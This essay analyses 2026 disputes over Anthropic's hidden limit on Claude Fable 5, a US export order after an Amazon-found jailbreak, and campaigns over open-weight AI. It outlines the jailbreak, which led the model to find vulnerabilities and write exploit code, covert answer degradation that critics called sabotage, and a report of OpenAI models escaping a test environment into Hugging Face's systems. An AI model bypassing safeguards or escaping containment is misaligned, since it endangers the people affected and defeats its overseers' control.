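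Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the limit to a worry that Fable 5 would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, perhaps without similar safeguards. The company was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but some might ignore them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The limit also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so its existence does not show whether safety or competition mattered more.

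A practical argument for hiding the filter was that a visible notice lets people trying to get around it see which requests trigger it and reword them until the notice stops appearing. To be equally effective, a visible filter has to cover a wider range of requests, so it blocks more innocent ones. But with a hidden filter, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning may wonder whether Anthropic weakened it on purpose, even if the filter affects only three requests in ten thousand.

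Weakening a model while it runs also had technical side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with apparent distress that Anthropic says it dealt with before launch.

### The researchers' objections and Anthropic's apology

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came from both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

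Jeremy Howard, who had written about the risks of GPT-2 in 2019, objected to the limit itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. This seriously weakens the safety argument if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because the limit exempts one of the fastest developers. Anthropic's reasoning works better if the danger is that careless developers will catch up, but it then depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, the assumption that critics of its power are least willing to accept.

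Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. But Anthropic aimed the limit at the development of large language models, not at most other uses of AI. Fable 5's separate biology classifiers were a more obvious obstacle to medical research.

Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new filter. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the system card. In its own apps, requests about frontier AI development now went to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a stated reason, and could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer automatically.

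### Did people object to the limit or the secrecy?

Lambert objected mostly to the secrecy. On launch day he wrote that the visible filters for hacking and biology could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. He asked why the company had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. Within two days Anthropic had done so, and he added a note to his Interconnects essay giving the company "props" for the quick change, but said it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken.

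Comparing Fable 5's limits also suggests that secrecy mattered. The visible filters switched models in up to 5 percent of sessions, while the hidden limit affected 0.03 percent of traffic. The units differ, but the hidden limit clearly affected far fewer people. Users complained that the visible filters were too sensitive, yet the hidden limit led to accusations of sabotage and a public apology. However, the hidden limit affected AI researchers, who have a large audience online and were testing the new model that week. An equally secret limit on tax advice might have attracted less attention.

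Howard and Neyshabur would have objected to a visible limit too, so adding a notice did not resolve their objections. Anthropic changed how it enforced the limit but did not remove it. Would-be competitors still lost Fable 5's help, but they could now tell when this happened and adjust their questions. Anthropic reversed course much faster than Stability AI, which took thirteen days to loosen the image filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Anthropic gave up less of its restriction.

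### The Commerce Department's order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

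A nationality check would have been difficult even with more time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models like these into their own products and internal tools. An American customer could therefore pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors without Anthropic knowing who had written them.

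The order was based on export control law, which lets the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. New export controls normally go through public comment, but as Lawfare explains, the department can make a licence compulsory at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

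The department had often sent such letters, mostly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter also departed sharply from the administration's earlier position. In May 2025, the administration had announced that it would scrap its predecessor's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

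Lawyers also questioned whether the department had the power to do this. Anthropic's weights never left its control, and foreign users only sent and received text. Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when a model answers a foreigner's question. If it does, the same reasoning could apply to every American chatbot with customers abroad. Lawfare called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The controls lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule.

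Members of Congress also asked questions about the order. In an 18 June letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote that it appeared to be a significant new use of export powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

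### How serious was the flaw?

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so those safeguards were the only difference between the public product and one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found the jailbreak. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly alarmed the administration.

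Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models could not find. It said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if one were enough to recall a product, no company could release a new model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

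Anthropic later tested its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but two outside experts broadly agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had talked to the technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

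The government had some reason to act before this testing was complete, because a narrow jailbreak could be the first sign of a broader one and the model was already in public use. But a ban on foreign nationals was an odd remedy, since an American could use the same jailbreak. The department probably restricted access by nationality because export law gave it that power. Just Security suggests that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, private orders like this one may be the only tool the department has.

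### A security measure or a punishment?

The order came less than four months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and many people suspected it was another punishment. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ball called it "cartoonish" either way, noting that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China.

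Others blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that described its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect the government to believe it. This criticism has some force, because Anthropic had spent two months telling officials and the public that this class of model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Officials were bound to be alarmed when they heard that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. But Anthropic had also said when it launched Fable 5 that no safeguards were perfect, and officials could have asked the company how serious this jailbreak was before banning the model.

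OpenAI's experience suggests that security was a real concern. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog's study of the episode, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its new GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI did so, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to slow Anthropic's main American competitor. The administration's bad relationship with Anthropic may still explain why Anthropic got a sudden order and OpenAI got a request.

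### The security executives' letter

Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. They argued mainly that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. To understand and repair a flaw, security teams often use the kind of code that Amazon's researchers had obtained. If the government punished companies for models that could write such code, developers might remove the ability, while Chinese developers and state hackers kept theirs.

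The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes a report that some of the signatories had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April. Someone could consistently support limits on public access and still object to an order that also cut off defenders. Project Glasswing rested on the idea that a model could be both dangerous in general use and valuable to defenders.

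### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This met part of the security leaders' complaint, but it would have been the easiest first step even without their letter, because the government could name the users and export officials are used to approving named recipients.

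The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the work many customers had bought the model to do.

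Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended. It presented them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them were concessions:

- Government testers would get expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
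- It would help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first. A scale like this might have given officials a reason to wait, though the companies drafting it have an interest in rating most jailbreaks as minor.

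The order extended the public's wait for a model of this class by 19 days. Of the 85 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and Fable 5's return on 1 July, ordinary customers had access for three. There is no good evidence that protest shortened the ban. The new classifier and two weeks of negotiation are enough to explain when it ended.

Meanwhile, some of the public anger had moved from the government to Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked discussions on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and found that anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and that distrust of Anthropic had overtaken it by 2 July. By then subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and from 8 July they would have to pay for it with credits. Some Hacker News users called this a bait and switch. Users also blamed Anthropic for the extra blocking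 of code, which resulted from the government's order.

### Did developers move to open models?

Lambert thought Anthropic's hidden limits, along with other news that week, could be "a major rallying point" for American open models, and said his colleagues who built them were more motivated than ever. He cited Nemotron 3 Ultra, a new model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, as a sign of strength. But NVIDIA had released it the week before Fable 5, so it was not a response to either restriction.

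The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown that followed the government's order. China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver* (2026) argued that an order meant to keep the best American model from foreigners had made a free Chinese download the best coding model they could use, and that many developers had rebuilt their tools around it and would not come back. Its main evidence was a high score in a public ranking and praise from Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who called GLM-5.2 the first open model good enough to be a "daily driver". This evidence is a good reason to try the model, but it does not show how many people switched.

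*Quantitative Analysis* reports usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The table gives each model developer's share of the text that users sent, and the last row gives the combined share of the five Chinese developers.

| Developer | 2–8 June (before launch) | 9–15 June (launch and order) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
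|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The blog concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic was handling about a fifth more text at the end of the month than at the start because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, which came in the week when many people were trying Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, its share was down by only 1.5 points.

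The last row is even harder to reconcile with a revolt, because Chinese developers already had two-thirds of the traffic before either restriction and their combined share was slightly lower at the end of June. DeepSeek, whose models the order did not cover, lost 6.8 points, far more than Anthropic. Most of GLM-5.2's new users could therefore have come from other Chinese models.

The daily figures support this. In the three days after the order, traffic to Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. (The zeros in the table must be wrong, since 63 billion a day was nearly 2 percent of the total.) Two of the three days were a weekend, when developers work less, but Monday's traffic was also below average. Z.ai's traffic rose only on 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2. The order may have made people more eager to try the new model,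 but a cheap and capable release would have attracted users anyway. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, the Chinese share of the world market for language models rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, according to figures from the research institute RAND cited by the blog.

Several factors might explain why so few customers left. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built a product that depended on it. Opus 4.8 was still available, so annoyed customers could return to the model they had used the week before without leaving Anthropic. They also had reason to expect a short ban. The Next Web reported that traders on two prediction markets put the chance of Fable 5 returning before 1 July at around 70 percent.

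These figures are inconclusive. OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily, so a sudden loss of customers should have appeared there first, but large companies often buy directly from an AI company and take months to change supplier. The figures also end before Fable 5 came back, so they don't show whether the developers who tried GLM-5.2 kept using it.

### Companies and governments look for alternatives

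The order seems to have changed companies' worries more than their choice of models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, wrote that the order had forced customers, especially in Europe, to recognise the danger of relying on American frontier models for anything essential. Many more American companies were also talking about open models, but the best ones were Chinese, and using them could harm a company's reputation. The US government might also restrict them one day, so a company that switched to them to escape one sudden ban could face another. Adding a second American supplier is a simpler way to protect against an order aimed at one company, though not against a rule for the whole industry.

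Foreign governments also reacted, mostly with requests and plans. India used the episode to speed up its domestic AI ambitions, according to The Next Web. Advisers to Andy Burnham, then the favourite to become Britain's prime minister, were working on a strategy to make the country less dependent on large American technology companies. The strategy also covered data centres, workers and digital markets, and Kahn's summary does not connect it to the order. The European Union asked for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence, which would make it more dependent on an American company, at least in the short term.

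In late June, DeepSeek closed its first round of outside investment, worth about $7 billion, and announced that it would at least double the size of every department. China AI Dispatch cites a report in The Information that Mythos had prompted this by shaking DeepSeek's confidence in its position. DeepSeek is unlikely to have raised that much money in the two weeks after the export order, so the model's abilities are a better explanation than the ban.

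## Campaigns against legal limits on open weights, 2024 to 2026

American technology companies and investors twice organised against proposed legal limits on open weights. In 2024 they fought SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, about three weeks after Claude Fable 5 went back on sale, reports spread that US officials might ban Chinese open models, and the chipmaker Nvidia led an open letter against restrictions. Neither limit came into force, so there is no delay to calculate, and the campaigns' effects have to be judged from what lawmakers and companies did next.

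### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut their models down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

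The duties did not ban open weights, but critics said two of them would deter developers from publishing weights. The first was the shutdown requirement, which Michigan Public (2024) called a "kill switch". A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's computer. The second was responsibility for altered copies. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, so a developer that published the weights might have to answer for an attack that someone carried out with an altered copy.

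Wiener amended the bill to address both objections, with more success on the first. In June he limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. In August he added a rule that anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model would become responsible for the result. But stripping out safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still be responsible for a model altered that way, which was the case it feared most.

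The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the liability, like the shutdown duty, as limited to models that developers "directly control". But in the final text, the duty of reasonable care also covered altered copies. Courts would have had to decide what reasonable care means when any user can remove a model's safeguards. A developer might have satisfied them by testing the model without its safeguards and publishing it only if it was still not very dangerous. Or a court might have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless in itself, as the bill's supporters would have wanted and its opponents feared.

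Wiener's other amendments that August helped developers of both closed and open models. They removed a proposed new regulator and the criminal penalties for false statements, and barred the state attorney general from seeking fines before a model had caused harm or an imminent threat.

### The two sides in California

Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that the liability would discourage open releases. OpenAI sold access to closed models, so concern for open weights cannot explain its opposition. It argued that the federal government, not a state, should regulate such risks.

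Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, defended open weights in Fortune in August 2024. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Her point about shutdowns was out of date, because Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty two months earlier. Andreessen Horowitz had funded her start-up, although her point about universities doesn't depend on that.

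The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk also supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them in August, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

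Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) did not mention open weights in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used for a risky purpose, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

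These reasons are awkward for those who had campaigned against the bill, because a law that followed Newsom's principles could reach small models, many of which have open weights. TheZvi, a blogger who supported SB 1047, replied to the message line by line. He pointed out that the "certain safeguards and policies" the bill required mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

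Newsom may have had other reasons. He opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several of those had lobbied him. The campaign probably mattered, but nothing in the message indicates that open weights were the deciding issue. Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work on another law.

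### A narrower law and a friendlier federal policy

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this one too, drawing on a report that Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts co-led by Li. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety rules, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

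SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no general duty to prevent catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to disclose much the same information as one that keeps them private, and is not responsible for what others do with their copies. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The opponents of SB 1047 had helped remove the provisions that most burdened open weights, although they had not prevented regulation.

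Federal policy was also moving against limits on open weights. In July 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models for danger but not to restrict them yet. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and told agencies to encourage open weights. It left the decision to publish with each developer and proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power. The reasons were mainly economic and geopolitical. The administration hoped that businesses and researchers around the world would build on American open models instead of Chinese ones.

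### Money for the midterms

Some of SB 1047's opponents later built a more permanent organisation. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) NOTUS reports that the committee and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Other donors included the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

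The network's publicly visible spending on the 2026 elections was much less than that. A tracker by Citation Needed, which lists advertising as late as mid-October, counts $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on 243 purchases. Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million in February. The gap between the two fundraising totals probably comes mostly from affiliated non-profit groups such as Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter rules and does not have to disclose its donors.

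Supporters of stricter rules also raised money. Anthropic gave $20 million to one such group, Public First Action, in February 2026, so the industry's money was on both sides. According to Fortune (2026), groups in favour of safety rules had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million by groups in favour of faster innovation.

Neither side gained much from its spending. Fortune found little return from 35 elections, and the two sides opposed each other in only one of them, a Democratic primary in New York. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes candidates who favoured safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. Leading the Future still had $31 million in mid-July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that no candidate was clearly winning or losing because of AI.

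A legislator who expects a rich super PAC to pay for attack advertisements may never introduce a bill, and election results would not show this. Any such effect would be on AI regulation in general, since Leading the Future was not an open-weights campaign and Brockman's own company kept its best models closed.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The next dispute began with Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, and many American companies already used Chinese models because they were cheap.

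Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to restrict such models and had tried before. In 2025 they had considered four measures:

- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence to deal with them
- an official warning about the risks of Chinese models
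- an executive order allowing American companies to host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, Chinese models had improved, and officials were more worried about hacking.

A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026) gives a slightly different account of the first measure. An interagency committee had approved adding the Chinese company DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the government had held back publication, apparently because of trade relations with Beijing.

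Officials then spoke more openly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and raised the possibility of sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling American models. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had done this, but argued that distillation was common in both countries.

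Just Security lists other ideas, including declaring a national emergency and the "puzzling" suggestion of using export controls to limit what American companies could take from abroad. No one published a draft of a ban, so companies were reacting to press reports and officials' remarks. That uncertainty may have encouraged them to fight, as uncertainty did in the reactance experiments.

### What would a ban have been for?

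The officials mixed several complaints that call for different remedies. The complaint about copying was about trade. If Moonshot had used American models to save money on training, it could undercut the companies it had copied. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, both described this as intellectual property theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration tried to distinguish large, covert operations from ordinary distillation, which many American developers also use.

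National security officials were more worried about dependence and hidden flaws. A later joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. American carriers had kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The committees also warned that Chinese models might have security flaws that ordinary testing would miss.

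The usual safety argument about open weights is that a criminal can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. Banning American companies from using Kimi K3 would have done little to prevent this, because the model would still be available online and criminals could ignore the ban. An American open model of equal ability would have been just as dangerous if misused, yet none of the reported proposals covered one. Concerns about hacking helped revive the idea of a ban, but the measures were designed for trade and national security.

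### Nvidia's letter

The letter appeared on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz.

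In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open weights let small organisations use advanced models without training one or paying high prices, increase competition, and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they opposed a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They asked the government to pay for shared computing and data, avoid "premature restrictions", and deal with unlawful copying through narrow rules.

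Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the letter never mentions China, although Chinese models prompted it. The omission was politically useful because it let companies defend open weights as an American tradition without defending Moonshot, and let the signatories avoid saying whether they thought Kimi K3 was safe.

An incident that month supported the argument about defenders. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) describes the break-in as a live test of the argument that open weights are harder to control. But the models that escaped were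 OpenAI's own, so the incident is better evidence that closed models can also be hard to control. It doesn't prove that defenders need open weights, since OpenAI or Anthropic could have approved Hugging Face to use a version with fewer refusals. However, a company under attack may not have time to wait for approval.

### OpenAI and Google sign, and Anthropic refuses

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three largest American sellers of closed models, were not on the first list. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

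OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. This was less of a reversal for OpenAI than it seemed, because the company had an open model and a spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The letter opposed legal limits on other people's weights but did not require signatories to publish their own, so both companies could sign it and keep selling access to closed models.

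By August the list had grown to about 270 names, according to the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It included Amazon, as well as EleutherAI and CoreWeave, which had once worked together to rebuild GPT-3.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on behalf of Anthropic, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and calling open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He thought this danger was the same whether or not the government published the weights, and that the worst case might be a secret model that only the Chinese army could use. He was also concerned about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.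 He agreed that open weights could make this more likely, but thought that banning American businesses from using them would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disputed two of its safety claims, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that the second may be false for biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter does not address this, because its only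 example of defence is cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days.

Critics were not persuaded. Sacks wrote that the whole technology industry except Anthropic had come out in favour of open source. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused the company of inconsistency because in June it had made much the same case against government restrictions on its own behalf. The comparison is only partly fair, because Anthropic had accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Compulsory testing would be one way to do that.

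Amodei was less isolated than he appeared from the list of signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the next day Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Some of these employees worked for companies that had just signed a letter warning against premature restrictions.

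### Would compulsory testing work for open weights?

The safety case for testing a model's capabilities before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones. A developer cannot recall published weights, so its last chance to prevent harm is before publication.

Testing by ability also answers Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, the California bill, which used training cost as a rough proxy for danger. Amodei wanted to test models directly for hacking, biological and alignment risks, and to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. But regulators would still need an inexpensive way to decide which models are capable enough to require a full test, and training cost and computing power are the obvious candidates.

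The same test would be harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. Suppose two models can both help an attacker build a weapon. The closed model's developer might pass by showing that its filters block nearly all such requests. Users can remove filters from an open model, so a sensible test would have to judge that model without them, and it would fail. If release depended on passing, people worried about catastrophic misuse would think the test was working properly, but a company that publishes weights would see it as an effective ban on its best models.

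The main disagreement behind the argument over the letter was probably whether protections should wait for evidence of actual harm. Amodei wanted to use tests to determine whether open models were riskier, and mentioned research on training methods that might make dangerous knowledge easier to remove. The signatories also called for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That would usually mean waiting until someone had been hurt, which may be too late for a model that nobody can recall.

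The proposal has practical weaknesses too. The United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models in July 2026, so no one could say what passing would involve. American law also cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because such weapons would endanger it too. In August 2026, Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for about two weeks of safety checks, which suggests that not all Chinese developers oppose testing. But the company then published a model whose safeguards Anthropic's testers easily bypassed.

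Some states were trying mandatory testing on a smaller scale. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months for catastrophic risks and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

### Principle and profit

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever someone trains or runs a model, whoever built it. Cloud companies gain from cheap models because they sell the computing power to run them, and software firms gain because they sell the finished product. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

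Past behaviour helps to distinguish conviction from self-interest. EleutherAI's volunteers had argued for openness since the group began, and they gave away their models in 2021 and 2022, when they had nothing to sell. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation had supported open software for decades. Nvidia, by contrast, kept the weights of its giant language model private in 2019, when publishing them would have brought bad publicity. By 2026 it was a major investor in open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, gives a figure of about $800 million for its stake in Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes weights and also signed the letter. Meta signed while keeping its own best model closed.

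Andreessen Horowitz was consistent in opposing SB 1047, funding Leading the Future and signing the letter, but its motives are harder to judge. In April, its employees Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that start-ups and researchers around the world would build on open tools because they were cheap and easy to change, and that whoever supplied the tools would supply the world's AI infrastructure. The firm may well believe this argument, but it may also profit from it, because it invests in start-ups that would save money by using open tools.

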